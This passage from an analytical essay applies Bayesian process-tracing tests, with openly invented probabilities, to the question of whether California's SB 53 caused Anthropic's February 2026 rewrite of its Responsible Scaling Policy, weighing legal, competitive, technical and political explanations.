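Suppose the researcher instead of the memo finds a public statement from the company saying "we already did this". Companies have reason to say so whether or not it is true. If the probability of the statement is 0.5 when the law mattered and 0.6 when it did not, the estimated probability that the law mattered falls only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.42) = 0.26.

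The same calculation shows how the four tests differ. All the probabilities in the table are invented, and each row starts from 0.30.

| Test | Probability of the clue if the law mattered | Probability if it did not | Result if the clue is there | Result if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
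| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Failing to find a clue is weak evidence if the researcher was unlikely to see it even if it existed. With full access to the company's files, finding no memo would lower the probability that SB 53 caused the decision from 0.30 to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.63) = 0.16. An outsider who had only a 10% chance of seeing an existing memo should lower it only to 0.29. Outsiders studying AI developers usually have similarly limited access, so the lack of public evidence that SB 53 caused a decision is a poor reason to conclude that it didn't.

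Two pieces of evidence count separately only if they are independent. If three interviewees learned about the memo at the same staff meeting, their accounts amount to little more than one piece of evidence. A study should also report results for several starting probabilities, because the same memo raises a starting probability of 0.10 to 0.40 and one of 0.50 to 0.86.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

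Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The company dropped a pledge to pause and moved at least one commitment, on security audits, to the compliance framework it had written for the law. The timing makes the law an obvious possible cause of these changes.

The pledge had been changing for some time. Zhu quotes the first version, from 2023, in which Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" when a model needed stronger safeguards that were not yet ready. Version 2.2 still included a promise to pause training certain models until stronger security was in place.

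Under version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model mainly in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model but has not yet made a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make that argument but has not yet matched their safeguards. Neither commitment applies if a less careful competitor is close behind.

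There are at least four explanations for the change, and each predicts somewhat different evidence.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The push for change follows the July 2025 amendments; lawyers remove promises that the state could enforce | The push began in February 2025; Anthropic already had a separate compliance framework |
| Competition | Promises come to depend on what rivals do | The new promises to delay do; so did an escape clause from October 2024 |
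| Technical difficulty | The company keeps the safeguards it has and drops those it can't build or measure | It kept existing safeguards and made more demanding ones recommendations for the whole industry |
| Politics | The company gives up on plans that relied on government action | It blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and slow federal action |

The timing is evidence against SB 53 having been necessary for the change. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had been pushing for it since February 2025, about five months before SB 53 contained any publication duties. This doesn't quite rule out the law as a cause. His proposal might have stalled until the prospect of fines persuaded his colleagues, or Anthropic might have been preparing for regulation in general, since the EU was already drafting its Code of Practice. Suppose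 such an early start has a probability of 0.2 if SB 53 was necessary for the change and 0.8 if it wasn't. A starting probability of 0.30 that the law was necessary then falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.56), or about 0.10.

SB 53's duty to comply also gave Anthropic little reason to drop the pledge, because that duty applies to its separate compliance framework. The law's ban on misleading statements did give lawyers some reason to remove a promise the company no longer expected to keep. The separate framework may also have made the voluntary policy easier to rewrite, because that policy no longer had to meet California's requirements.

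Anthropic's explanation centres on competition. Its new policy describes a "collective action" problem in which, if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet. A published explanation is weak evidence on its own, because a company worried about losing revenue might say the same. Older documents are stronger evidence. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had allowed itself since October 2024 to weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Zhu found that OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Both clauses predate SB 53's publication duties.

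Technical difficulty explains which promises Anthropic kept. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says that it had implemented its current set of stronger safeguards (ASL-3) at a reasonable cost, and the new policy retains them. It doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

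To illustrate how hard the higher levels are, Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes SL5, its most demanding security standard, as "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic moved SL4, one level lower, from its own commitments to its industry recommendations. The difficulty of SL5 doesn't show that SL4 was out of reach.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced the company into very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund count this among the justifications for the change, and it would apply even without SB 53 or a hostile government.

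Politics is hard to separate from competition. If the federal government had required every developer to meet the same standard, Anthropic would have had less reason to fear falling behind. The announcement describes SB 53 as a success, an example of governments starting to require the kind of framework Anthropic had pioneered. But SB 53 doesn't require any company to pause, so it did nothing to solve the problem Anthropic gave as its main reason.

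SB 53 probably had more influence on other parts of the rewrite. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and deals with statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance frameworks. This is close to smoking-gun evidence that the law shaped how Anthropic divided its documents. The law's influence on the security-audit commitment is less certain, because Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's account of the revision that connects that commitment with the compliance framework.

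Regulation may also have influenced the new Risk Reports. Anthropic will publish them every three to six months, and they cover some models that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund find the reports' content broadly consistent with the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires and the model reports under the EU Code. Anthropic traces the Risk Reports to a report on its safeguards from May 2025, before the July amendments. Both explanations could be true if the company had already found such reports useful and the law made regular ones easier to produce.

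The public record best supports the view that Anthropic dropped the pledge because of competition and the difficulty of the higher safeguards, in a political climate that offered no solution to either. SB 53 seems to have affected which document each promise appeared in. None of this yet amounts to a change in safety methods. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and even before the rewrite they had doubted that the company would ever pause.

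Interviews could test this reading with little effort, because the most useful records should exist. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. If Anthropic followed that procedure for version 3.0, there should be dated drafts and board papers. A researcher could ask Karnofsky when the pause pledge first disappeared from a draft, ask the lawyers what they changed after September 2025, and ask a former employee whether the two accounts match. The lawyers may refuse to discuss their advice, but the dates of the drafts might still be available.

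A draft from the spring of 2025 that already lacked the pledge would almost rule out the legal explanation. If the probability of finding such a draft were 0.05 under that explanation and 0.6 otherwise, the estimate of 0.10 for the legal explanation would fall below 0.01. The drafts might instead show that the pledge survived until December 2025, when a lawyer struck it out and cited SB 53. If the probability of that finding were 0.3 under the legal explanation and 0.01 otherwise, the estimate would rise from 0.10 to 0.77.
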